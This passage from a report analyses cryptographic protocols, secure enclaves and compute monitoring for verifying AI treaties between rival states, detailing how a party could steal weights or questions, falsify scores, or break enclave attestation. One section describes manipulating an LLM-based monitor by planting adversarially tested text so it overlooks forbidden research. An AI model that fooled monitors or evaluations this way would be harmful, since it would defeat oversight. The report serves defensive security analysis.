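Other designs allow a cruder theft, in which one party gets the other to decrypt the wrong thing. In *PrivDNN* (2026), the data owner runs part of an encrypted model and sends the result to the model owner for decryption. If the data owner sends the encrypted weights instead, the model owner decrypts them and hands over its own model. The proposed remedy is to mix in extra neurons whose weights the data owner doesn't have.

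*PrivDNN* also considers a dishonest model owner, who enters weights of ones and zeros so that parts of the other side's input pass through the network unchanged. According to *PrivDNN*, the victim should notice because the model's accuracy collapses. Relying on that drop works for a customer who wants good predictions, but in an inspection, a model that gets everything wrong looks harmless. A could therefore read B's questions while its model receives a low score.

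A neutral computer between the two states can also leak the weights. Sperling and Kulkarni's *SONNI* describes a server that runs a provider's model on a client's encrypted data. A malicious server can encrypt the model's parameters with the client's key and send them in place of the result. The provider can't detect the swap because it can't read the encrypted data. It could insist on checking the result first, but then it would learn what the model had predicted about the client. Two states could accept that if the result is only a score that A is supposed to learn anyway.

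Even protocols that defend against cheating clients can leak information if engineers modify them carelessly. Fang and colleagues examined SIMC, a faster successor to MUSE that also checks the client's messages. They found that combining it with reusable garbled circuits, which save work because each can be used for many inputs, may reveal the inputs and outputs of each non-linear layer to the client. The client could then recover the weights by linear regression. When they tried this on one layer of a seven-layer image network, the mean squared error stayed below 0.0001.

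### Stealing questions by making the protocol fail

A can learn B's questions without receiving a message that contains them. In a *selective failure* attack, a party corrupts the protocol so that it fails for only one value of a secret bit, and the failure reveals the bit.

Suppose the states use a garbled circuit and A builds it. For each bit of B's questions, A offers two keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and B collects the one it needs by oblivious transfer. Lindell and Pinkas describe an attack in which A corrupts the 0-key for the first bit and does everything else correctly. If the bit is 1, B gets a working key, finishes the run and never learns of the attack. If the bit is 0, B's key doesn't work and B has to stop. Either way, A learns the bit by seeing whether B finishes. Mohassel and Riva list this among the well-known problems that remain even when B checks a sample of A's circuits.

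A has put a useless key into the oblivious transfer. The transfer still delivers exactly one of the two keys and conceals B's choice, as it should, so a better oblivious transfer would not help.

At one bit per run, A would need 1,600 runs to learn a 200-letter question encoded at 8 bits per letter. But A can use the same method to test a guess about the whole question. For every bit, A spoils the key that does not match the guess, so the run succeeds only if the whole guess is right. If A's spies have obtained a list of possible questions, A can test one per run, and when the guess is right, B sees a normal inspection.

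Protocols based on shares have a similar weakness. Suppose a step multiplies one of A's numbers by a secret bit of B's, and A adds 5 to its number beforehand. The product changes by 5 if the bit is 1 and stays the same if the bit is 0. If the error is large enough to make the score jump or the run crash, A can learn the bit by seeing whether that happens.

B cannot easily respond to such an attack. As Lindell and Pinkas note, a complaint would tell A that the bit was 0, so B has to keep quiet to protect its input. An obvious defence has the same problem. A builds many copies of the circuit, and B opens half of them for inspection and evaluates the rest. If B stops whenever the remaining copies disagree, A can make them disagree only when a chosen bit has a certain value, and whether B stops reveals the bit. Lindell and Pinkas conclude that B must accept the majority result and carry on, even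 if it knows that A has tried to cheat. An inspecting state could then have good evidence of a treaty violation but be unable to mention it without revealing part of its test.

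## Which private model-evaluation protocols make the assumption?

Most of these attacks work only because the protocol's security proof relies on a party's good behaviour. Designers usually mention this in a short passage on the threat model, which is easy to miss. Three questions help to find it in any design:

1. Who carries out each step?
2. What does the security proof assume about that party?
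3. What would expose a deviation?

In the last step of the running example, each state sends its share of the score. The proof assumes that both send their true shares, and nothing would expose a false one.

### Private inference for language models

*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical system for running a language model on a customer's private text. The customer encrypts the text and keeps the only decryption key. The model's owner computes the linear layers using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted data. Before a non-linear layer, the customer decrypts the numbers, which are still hidden by a random mask, and the two sides continue the computation on secret shares.

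In an inspection, B would be the customer and A the owner. A alone would compute the linear layers, which contain almost all of the weights. The proof assumes that A uses the agreed weights throughout. If A skipped a layer or switched weights partway through, B would still decrypt masked numbers that look random, just as it would if A had used the agreed weights.

Zhu and colleagues prove that EncFormer is secure in the semi-honest model if each of its components is. The proof joins the components' simulators in order, so it can't cover a deviation that the components' proofs leave out. They state the semi-honest assumption in the body, but the abstract doesn't mention it.

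Like EncFormer, most frameworks for private transformer inference assume semi-honest parties. *Mosformer*, an October 2025 paper by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, compares 15 frameworks, including its own. Seven run between two parties, four add a trusted third party that prepares material in advance, and four use three servers. Only Privformer and Mosformer can withstand a malicious party, and both need three servers of which at most one is corrupt. The 11 frameworks that two states could run alone or with a trusted third party all assume semi-honest parties. Cheng and colleagues call maliciously secure two-party transformer inference "an open and important challenge".

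They had a reason to emphasise this gap, because Mosformer fills part of it, but later papers bear them out. Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *SecureRouter*, save time by sending each encrypted query to the smallest model that can handle it. *FESC* (2026) adapts private inference to long texts, and *DegreeSpar* (2026) speeds it up by leaving out part of the computation. All three use the semi-honest model and call it standard. (SecureRouter would suit an inspection badly in any case, because it hides which model gave the answer.)

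The first four rows of the table follow the comparison by Cheng and colleagues.

| System | Computing parties | Adversary assumed | Outside helper needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT, BumbleBee, NEXUS and four others | 2 | Semi-honest | None |
| SIGMA, SHAFT, MPCFormer, SecFormer | 2 | Semi-honest | Trusted dealer |
| PUMA, Ditto | 3 | Semi-honest | Third server |
| Privformer, Mosformer | 3 | Malicious, at most one of the three | Third server |
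| SecureRouter | 2 | Semi-honest | Dealer, in the software it runs on |
| EncFormer | 2 | Semi-honest | None |
| FESC | 2 | Semi-honest | Source of correct random values, prepared in advance |
| DegreeSpar | 2 | Semi-honest | Depends on the framework it speeds up |

SecureRouter runs on the CrypTen platform. According to *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023), CrypTen assumes that a third-party dealer supplies its random values, although the two sides could use other protocols to generate them together.

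The dealer's values make it easy to multiply shared numbers. To help the states multiply *x* by *y*, the dealer picks random numbers *a* and *b* and hands out shares of *a*, of *b* and of their product *c*. The states reveal the differences *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which look random, and compute shares of the product from

*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*)

Suppose *x* is 37 and *a* is 90. Both states then see the difference as 48, because 37 − 90 = −53 and −53 + 101 = 48. If one state has bribed the dealer to reveal *a*, it can recover *x* by adding 90 to 48 and subtracting 101, which gives 37. A dealer can therefore expose a secret without taking part in the computation or seeing the secret.

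*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) presents a design that does achieve malicious security, and reports results for language models up to LLaMA2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. But the design relies on trusted hardware modules to generate its random values, and the main alternative in the paper's comparison gets them from a dealer. Two states could use either version only if they found a module or a dealer they both trusted. They could also run a model under a general-purpose, maliciously secure protocol without such a helper, but that would be much less efficient.

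### Private benchmarking with TRUCE

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) comes much closer to the inspection problem, since its goal is to test language models on secret questions. It cites an estimate that researchers had leaked about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to closed models just by testing them through the companies' services.

TRUCE offers five arrangements. The model's owner can run the questions on its own service if it promises not to train on them. If the model is public, the owner of the questions can download it and run the test. The two owners can also send the model and the questions to a trusted third party or to a secure enclave. In the fifth arrangement, they use EzPC, a system based on MPC.

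Rajore and colleagues write that EzPC lets organisations compute on private data without trusting each other or anybody else. They add that the most efficient systems, including EzPC, typically assume "semi-honest behavior", meaning that the participants run the code faithfully. They cite MP-SPDZ for protocols that avoid this assumption, but don't include any in their experiments.

In those experiments, EzPC ran the SIGMA protocol between two virtual machines, one for the model's owner and one for the questions' owner. Cheng and colleagues list SIGMA among the frameworks that depend on a trusted third party to prepare and distribute the keys. The arrangement is meant for owners who trust nobody, yet it depends on both owners following the protocol and on the third party being honest.

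Rajore and colleagues do plan for cheating on the quality of the questions. An auditor picks 100 questions at random and checks them. If fewer than 95% of all the questions were good, the chance that all 100 would pass is below 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). The owner has to commit to every question beforehand, so it can't improve the chosen ones once it knows which they are. A dishonest owner could still show the auditor one set and use another in the test, so Rajore and colleagues require a zero-knowledge proof that the two sets are the same.

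State A would welcome such an audit, since B might have tuned its questions until the model misbehaved. The auditor would see 100 of the questions, so B would want the auditor to be someone other than A. But the audit and the proof only cover what B enters. Either state can still alter its shares while a semi-honest protocol is running.

### Protocols that trust one side

Some designs allow one party to be malicious and assume that the other is semi-honest. They have less overhead than designs that protect against malicious behavior by either party, partly because the designers can give the semi-honest party the tasks where cheating would be hardest to detect.

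MUSE, the defence that Lehmkuhl and colleagues built against their own attack, protects the model's owner from customers. The customer's shares carry message authentication codes that the owner can check, so a customer who shifts a value before a ReLU to learn the weights would get caught. The owner also builds the garbled circuits for the non-linear layers, and the customer evaluates them. This helps because a malicious evaluator can do little harm to a correctly built circuit.

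*SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues), *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) and *CRISP* (Fang and colleagues) adopt the same threat model. These later systems mainly improve efficiency.

These designs rely on the server's reputation, but in an inspection A would run the server. A would build the circuits and hold the key that checks the tags. The proof assumes that A does this honestly, and B has no matching key to check A. MUSE, SIMC and CRISP would therefore protect A's weights, but B could receive a false score, and A could possibly steal B's questions.

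Other designers trust the customer but not the owner. Of these designs, *VerifyML* is the closest to an inspection. It lets a customer check whether a model makes more mistakes about some groups, such as ethnic groups, than about others. The customer enters test cases, receives the model's predictions and calculates the largest difference in error rates between any two groups. Because checking the owner's work takes a lot of computation, the protocol moves most of the operations to the customer.

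The designers consider the customer semi-honest because it plans to use the model afterwards and needs to know whether it is fair. That is a good reason not to falsify the result, but it doesn't stop the customer stealing the weights. State B might want a high score, so it wouldn't even have that reason to be honest.

*Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2023) catches a cheating owner without changing the underlying protocol. The customer makes several copies of each query, adds public examples whose correct answers it already knows, and shuffles everything so the owner can't tell which is which. A wrong answer to one copy of a query won't match the answers to the other copies, and a bad model will get too many of the public examples wrong. With 512 queries and five copies of each, Dong and colleagues put the chance of undetected cheating at no more than 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

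This works for a customer who wants a good medical model, because a model that gets known cases wrong is either bad or tampered with. In an inspection, however, a harmless model would also get questions about nerve agents wrong. If A silences the same neurons in every run, so that its model fails only on dangerous questions, all five copies of a dangerous question would get the same wrong answer. Public examples wouldn't help either, unless B already knew how many of the dangerous ones A's real model could answer. *Fusion* would still catch A if it changed its answers at random, but A has no reason to do that.

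*Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the owner commit to a model and prove its accuracy before the customer uses it. The protocol that follows is roughly MUSE with the roles reversed. The customer holds the key that checks the owner's tags, and the owner evaluates the garbled circuits instead of building them. The protocol is meant to stop the owner from stealing queries as well as from falsifying answers. Chen and colleagues warn that a malicious server can steal a customer's inputs while the results still look correct, so B couldn't rely on strange scores to reveal that A was reading its questions.

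Of these protections, a treaty check most needs the one against A. The inspection is meant to find out something that A may want to hide, and a protocol that trusts A on this point gives B little more than A's word. But A would be foolish to accept a protocol that protected only B, because A's weights may have been very expensive to produce and B is a rival that would like to have them. A would probably refuse the inspection or submit a model it didn't mind losing.

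Running one protocol of each kind would give B a trustworthy score from *Conan*, but it wouldn't keep either state's secrets safe. A could try to steal the questions during the MUSE run, and B could try to steal the weights during the *Conan* run. An inspection needs a single protocol that withstands both a malicious A and a malicious B.

The existing one-sided protocols would also need adapting to language models. MUSE supports convolutional networks with ReLU layers, and *VerifyML* and *Fusion* report experiments on image networks such as ResNet-18 and ResNet50.

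### From paying customers to inspectors

Zhu et al. and Zhang et al. offer their systems to cloud services whose customers have sensitive medical, legal or financial data. Contracts and reputation may justify the semi-honest assumption in that setting. Neither group claims that rival governments could rely on its system. The assumption becomes a problem if someone uses such a protocol for oversight without revisiting the threat model.

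Several authors have proposed this kind of technology for oversight. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe almost the same problem as that of states A and B, but between an AI company and an outside evaluator. They call it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. They discuss cryptographic and hardware-based solutions and argue that current methods do too little to protect the evaluator's secrets.

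In Bucknall and colleagues' definition, "information" includes assurances, for example that what the evaluator receives from the company is accurate. They also warn that a company may have an incentive to swap models between the test and the public release. By their standard, a semi-honest protocol would solve only part of the problem, because it gives the evaluator no assurance against a company that deviates from the protocol.

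They also list the model's architecture as something a company may want to hide. In most of the protocols above, the customer has to know the architecture, since both sides need to agree on which operations to perform. Rajore and colleagues point out that MPC-based systems such as EzPC assume this. A state whose advantage came from a new architecture would have to disclose it before the inspection began, even if the protocol were perfectly secure.

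Evaluators also want more than a score. Bucknall and colleagues explain that next-word probabilities let an evaluator get precise results from fewer runs. But those probabilities reveal more about the weights. A spy trying to copy the model could make the same request as an evaluator who wants a better measurement, so A would have reason to resist it under any protocol.

Governments have begun to explore these tools. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing across organisations. OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* lists MPC, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs among the technologies behind its audit software.

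*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes OpenMined's trial with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, which used a secure enclave to hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which is about treaties, also relies mainly on enclaves for secure evaluations. Neither is evidence that anyone has tried to verify a treaty with a semi-honest protocol. The greater risk is that an engineer might choose one if two governments asked for an MPC version, since the fastest published systems for language models are nearly all semi-honest.

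*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests a more ambitious use of MPC, called shared model governance, in which nobody can train or run a model unless all the parties agree. For example, two states might develop a model together and each keep a share of its weights. A semi-honest protocol would be a particularly poor choice here, because if one state could extract the other's share by deviating during an authorised run, it would have the whole model and could use it from then on without the other's agreement.

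## Do secure hardware enclaves remove the assumption?

A *secure enclave* is a part of a computer that hides its data from the computer's operator and can prove which program it is running. If two states send the model and the questions to an enclave, they no longer hold shares of the score, so A has no share to change from 80 to 60. The enclave takes the place of the trusted third party in the ideal arrangement.

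A secure enclave has to keep its operator out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that software alone can't do this, because whoever controls the operating system could switch the protection off. The processor therefore blocks the operating system from the enclave's memory and disables the debugging tools that would let an operator watch or alter the program.

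The enclave also has to convince two distant states that it is running the program they agreed on. The method is called *remote attestation*. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works. Applied to the inspection, the steps are:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
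2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory.
3. Each layer of software computes a *hash* of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anybody alters a single bit.
4. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys for receiving messages. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the new public key and a random number that the state requesting the report has just sent. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
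5. A and B each check the certificate, the random number and the hashes. If they can rebuild the software from its source code and get an identical file, they can work out the correct hashes themselves.
6. A encrypts its weights for the enclave, and B encrypts its questions. The enclave decrypts both, computes the score, sends it out and shuts down.

Suppose A hosts the enclave and adds a line to the program that subtracts 20 from every score. The hash changes, so B sees that the report doesn't match the program it approved and doesn't send its questions. A can't log in later to make the change, because the agreed software has no remote login. A can switch the computer off, but a maliciously secure protocol between two parties can't prevent that either. A can also enter the wrong model. Apart from these two options, attestation seems to force even a malicious A to follow the protocol.

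B has to approve the program, but A's part of it may reveal the architecture of A's model. Trask and colleagues point out that even a secret architecture consists of elementary operations from open-source libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers. A can black out the sensitive parts of its code, and the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. B then knows that the hidden code can't send B's questions to A. B doesn't know whether the hidden code gets the best answers out of the model, but if it spoils the answers, the effect is the same as if A had entered a different model.

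### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in this way. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, tested it first, using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a second test with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

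The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the exchange and ran code only after both sides had approved it. The AVERI test ran on Google Cloud, in an enclave that combined an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, so they learned much more than a score.

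The 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute had much less at stake than the 2026 pilot. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the trial used only public assets, testing GPT-2 on a five-row sample of a biology dataset. In 2026 the partners entrusted real secrets to the enclave, which is good evidence that organisations will use one. It is weaker evidence about how well an enclave resists attack, since everyone involved wanted the pilot to succeed.

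Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. Trask and colleagues are more careful in the technical report, writing that an enclave does not make cheating impossible and that a cloud provider and a chip maker could defeat it together. A user has to believe that the two are unlikely to collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, so AVERI was relying on Intel and NVIDIA to keep Google out of the enclave.

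Trask and colleagues also list some gaps. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI could not inspect all of the code or hold all of it to the agreed list, because some of Gemini's software was proprietary and would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Although the enclave's operating system is open source, outsiders can't reproduce it exactly because each build uses private signing keys.

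These seem like reasonable compromises for a pilot. If Google had stolen the prompts, it could have trained a model to do better on one benchmark, but it would have risked a scandal. The argument that reputation deters cheating therefore holds fairly well here, although it fails for secretive states.

In verification between states, State A takes Google's place. A owns the model, houses the computers and signs the report that should convince B that those computers run the agreed program. If the chip maker is in A's territory, A may be able to order it to help secretly. The assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude then becomes an assumption that A is honest. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so in an agreement between the United States and China, China would bear this risk whether it was inspecting or being inspected.

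### Keys and firmware

Attestation works only while the signing keys stay secret. If A got hold of a genuine key, it could sign a report with all the right hashes on behalf of an ordinary computer. B would find the certificate, the random number and the hashes in order, and send its questions to a machine that A can read. A could also return any score it liked. As with the semi-honest protocol, nothing would expose the deviation.

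Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the service provider must guarantee that this key has not leaked. It is natural to ask this of a company selling computing time, but in an inspection, the inspectors would have to accept the guarantee from the host, which may be the state under suspicion.

The states also have to trust software that neither can check. An enclave's lowest layers, the processor's own firmware, are closed-source, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them and compare hashes. Trask and colleagues consider this unavoidable but limited, because the firmware is the same for every customer and an operator can't vary it to target one victim. Identical firmware offers less protection against a manufacturer that works with a government, because every chip could contain the same flaw while only that government knew how to exploit it.

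Accidental flaws are a more ordinary concern. Google's security review of TDX 1.5, the Intel technology behind such enclaves, found several new vulnerabilities. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes NVIDIA's GPU system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to piece together how it worked before they could test it. Reviews like these make enclaves safer, and companies can install fixes as they appear, but a fix doesn't help a state whose weights have already leaked.

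### Who keeps the computer?

A will want the inspection computer on its own territory so that its weights stay there, but B won't want to send its questions to a building that A controls. Whoever hosts the computer can open it and work on it for months with the best equipment a state can buy. The attestation report covers the software, so it may look normal even after somebody has tampered with the hardware.

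Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on enclaves from major chip makers. The makers' own documents mostly say that defending against such attacks is not part of what they offer:

- AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a security bulletin, states that physical attacks are out of scope for its enclave technology and that the company plans no countermeasures.
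- Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company considers physical attacks of this type out of scope.
- Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, count "basic physical attacks" as in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope.

In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) lists full protection of secrecy and integrity against software attacks, but only partial protection of secrecy against physical attacks. Integrity protection against physical attacks is partial in one mode and absent in the other, and neither mode stops an attacker from replacing current data with an older copy.

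These limits make sense for the cloud, where the customer mainly fears hackers, other customers and the occasional dishonest employee. The data centre has guards, and the provider has little reason to attack its own machines. If A hosts the inspection, the guards will work for A, which may have a reason to attack the machines.

Some designs for AI audits assume more protection than chipmakers guarantee. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) includes physical attackers in its threat model and says that isolation and memory encryption keep them out. Its prototype runs on Amazon's enclaves, but the paper says the protocol would also work on Intel's and AMD's, whose guarantees don't cover physical attackers. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, is stricter in its recommendations for protecting dangerous models from the most capable states. An enclave for such a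 model must include protections against physical attack, according to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

The states could add such protection themselves. *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's report on a May 2026 meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, mentions enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering, and open-source hardware that both sides could inspect. But it says attestation from a data centre that a state-level adversary controls is probably not enough on its own. Measurements from outside, such as the data centre's power consumption, would probably be harder to manipulate in some ways, according to the report.

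If a neutral country hosts the computer, one state might secretly recruit that country, just as it might recruit a neutral party invited into the protocol. The host would also have both states' secrets in one machine.

An enclave makes cheating much harder. With a semi-honest protocol, A only has to change a number on its own computer, which any competent programmer could do. With an enclave, A has to break the chip's security or obtain a protected key. That would stop most companies and probably many states, but a leading military power may be able to do it through a research project whose budget is modest compared with the value of a frontier model. If the project succeeded, A could cheat in every later inspection, and B would be no more likely to notice than if A had sent a false share.

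### A plan that both parties sign

Some checks are hard to write as ordinary code. If a treaty forbade a certain kind of research, for example, somebody would have to read many internal documents to find out whether it was going on. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes having an open-source language model do that reading inside an enclave. The two parties sign a plan listing what the model may look for, and both must sign any change. The main intended use is commercial. An AI company could scan a customer's chats for misuse, and the customer could verify that the company was not scanning them for anything else.

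A public prototype runs the whole procedure. It assumes two parties who distrust each other and may try to learn more than the agreed output or make the computation deviate from the plan. They don't want to get caught, which makes them close to covert adversaries. Both parties trust the enclave's hardware and attestation, and trust the language model to classify ordinary inputs faithfully.

Relying on the language model creates a weakness that a fixed scoring program wouldn't have. Since the model is open, A can download it, test texts privately until one makes the model overlook the forbidden research, and plant that text in its documents. The enclave would then run the agreed program correctly but attest to a wrong answer. The designers suggest choosing at random among several models at the last moment, and letting each side put its own secret filter in front of the model to catch manipulated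 documents. They also suggest limiting the output, if necessary to a single bit per run, so that even a model under A's influence could reveal very little.

The prototype is a demonstration, and anybody can sign in as either party and see both sides' data. No determined opponent has tested it yet. Its designers say that two users who both trust Amazon might be happy to run the system on Amazon's computers, but that a deployment between the United States and China might require much more careful thought about weaknesses in the hardware and software.

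### Why states might use enclaves anyway

Enclaves are much faster than MPC. Trask and colleagues cite an earlier NVIDIA article that puts the computational overhead below 5%. NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead for Qwen 3.5, an open-weight language model, on its newer Blackwell chips. These are the vendor's own measurements, but even if the true overhead were ten times higher, an enclave would still be far faster than even a semi-honest protocol. According to Trask and colleagues, the main bottleneck is now the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

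Results on older hardware were less favourable. Schnabl and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in an enclave without a GPU, at 21.7 times the cost of ordinary GPU inference. They compressed the model to fit it into memory, storing its weights at lower precision. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions in a general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU, although part of that difference came from a shorter context. Treaty inspectors could not ignore such a gap, because A's model might pass only in its compressed form.

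GPU enclaves have removed much of this problem for models that fit on a single chip. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) could cite only tests on a small language model, and said the technique had to become significantly more efficient to be viable for frontier systems. Seven months later, Google announced the pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But that test used one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes.

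Larger models have to run on many chips, and the connections between those chips need protection too. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that in NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode for the Hopper generation, data travels between the GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts it. According to NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack of chips at nearly full speed. If so, model size will soon be a smaller obstacle to inspecting frontier models than the question of who has physical access to the rack.

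### Enclaves from several makers

Two states that can't agree on a manufacturer could use several. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different makers and letting each party decide later which attestation it trusts. A false score would then go unnoticed only if the attacker had broken all the enclaves. But every enclave would hold a complete copy of the weights and the questions, so an attacker could steal them by breaking any one enclave.

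Suppose there are three enclaves, and the attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each one, independently of the others. It must break all three to falsify the score unnoticed, which has a 0.1% chance (0.1³). It can steal the secrets by breaking any one of them, which has about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³), compared with 10% for a single enclave. B might accept that trade-off because it mainly wants a true score, but A probably wouldn't, because the risk to its weights would nearly triple.

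The states can avoid this by combining enclaves with secret sharing, so that no enclave holds a whole secret. CrypTFlow, a system that Microsoft researchers published in 2020, used enclaves in roughly this way. Three parties ran a semi-honest protocol on shares. To make it secure against malicious parties, each ran its part inside an enclave on its own computer. The enclave computed each message with the agreed code and signed it, and the other parties accepted only signed messages. A party that wanted to send 60 instead of 80 could not get the 60 signed.

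CrypTFlow took about 30 seconds to run large image-recognition networks with semi-honest security and under two minutes with malicious security. Malicious security therefore increased the running time by roughly a factor of four at most. The increase was far larger in the satellite tests by Brandon and colleagues, but those involved a different task on much weaker computers.

CrypTFlow also requires less of the hardware than a single shared enclave does. If A reads its enclave's memory, it finds only its own weights and shares, which it is allowed to know. The enclave only has to stop A from changing the program or stealing the signing key. But the enclave is in A's building. If A extracts the key, it can sign the 60, and B is again running a semi-honest protocol with a malicious partner.

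If a protocol's malicious security rests on mathematics alone, B can rely on the guarantee even when A completely controls its own computer. A protocol that gets its random values from trusted hardware, as the 2026 design for LLaMA2-7B does, still needs that hardware to resist tampering by its owner.

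## Which compute-monitoring and training-proof designs expect a cheating state?

A treaty may also limit how states train and use their models. To check such a limit, State B has to find out what thousands of State A's chips have been computing for months, which it can't learn by testing a single model. Most researchers working on this problem have arms control in mind, so they assume that A may cheat. Their designs replace many of A's promises with measurements, but each still depends on A in some way, usually because B has to know where all the chips and cables are.

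### States determined to hide something

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for methods that work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance". Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect attempts at subversion to come from "well-resourced state actors", and suggest thinking of the United States and China checking each other. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) adopt pessimistic assumptions and write that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it.

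These phrases describe an opponent's motives and resources. They don't specify which steps the opponent may corrupt, as a cryptographic definition would, so that has to be worked out for each mechanism. Baker and colleagues make this easier by dividing the task into four claims that B has to check:

1. A's declared uses of its chips took place as declared.
2. Those uses comply with the rules.
3. A's declared chips did no other large-scale work.
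4. A has no large, undeclared collection of chips.

A sensible cheat will attack whichever claim B checks least well. If B would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a secret data centre only 20% of the time, A will build a secret data centre.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that states could get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress.

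A design meant to catch a cheating state can still leave out one way to cheat. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines what B could learn from a power meter. It assumes that A controls the work, the chips' clock speeds and the numbers they process, but also that the meter's readings can be trusted and that "the declared computation really ran". Suppose A declares a chatbot service that would account for 80% of the metered electricity. If the service never ran, A could have used that 80% for secret training, and the reading would still fit the declaration. The paper leaves this problem to other methods, such as re-running the declared work. Baker and colleagues combine power meters with re-running for the same reason.

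One of Scher and Thiergart's favoured methods depends less on A's honesty. The states divide A's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry a chatbot's text but not the far larger updates that chips exchange during training, so A can't efficiently combine many groups for a large training run. B doesn't have to see any code or trust what A says about its work, but it does have to know that there is no faster cable. The limit may also stop working if researchers find ways to train with less communication.

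### Recording everything that goes in and out

A more ambitious design records what the chips send and receive. Cankaya describes it in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya assumes two states with the best hackers in the world, each of which colludes with all of its own companies. One state wants to break the rules in secret, and the other wants to steal the first state's weights, code and data.

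Cankaya then narrows this to covert adversaries in Aumann and Lindell's sense. Both states want to stay in the agreement, so neither can afford to get caught even once. Most of the design is there to create a real risk of detection. For a single chatbot request, it works like this:

1. The request reaches a group of A's servers through a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A *network tap*, a device that copies whatever passes through a cable, sees both, mixed in with all the other traffic.
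2. The tap computes hashes of the traffic, signs them and sends them to B. It doesn't interpret the traffic, and nobody can reprogram it.
3. A glass splitter gives A a copy of everything the tap sends. A recomputes the hashes, so it would notice if B's tap sent anything else.
4. A keeps the traffic itself and writes a list of what each stretch of hashes contains, such as a chatbot's answer or a file transfer.
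5. Weeks or years later, B picks some of the hashes at random. A has to enter the matching traffic into a set of isolated computers in its own data centre.
6. Those computers check the traffic against the hashes. They then run the model that A says it used on the same request and see whether they get the same answer. They also check whether the treaty allows that model and that use.
7. B receives a minimal verdict. If nothing is wrong, this could be just the list of hashes that the computers checked.

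Later checks can expose a lie in A's list. If A edits the stored traffic, the hashes no longer match. If A used a forbidden model but names a permitted one, the permitted model will probably give a different answer. If A claims to have lost the traffic, it fails the challenge.

Random checks are powerful because the number B needs doesn't depend on how much A's chips do. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *n* checks find at least one false record with probability

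1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, B has a 95% chance of catching A if one record in a thousand is false, whether there are a million records or a trillion. If only one in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3%. The method therefore works best for rules that A can break only on a large scale.

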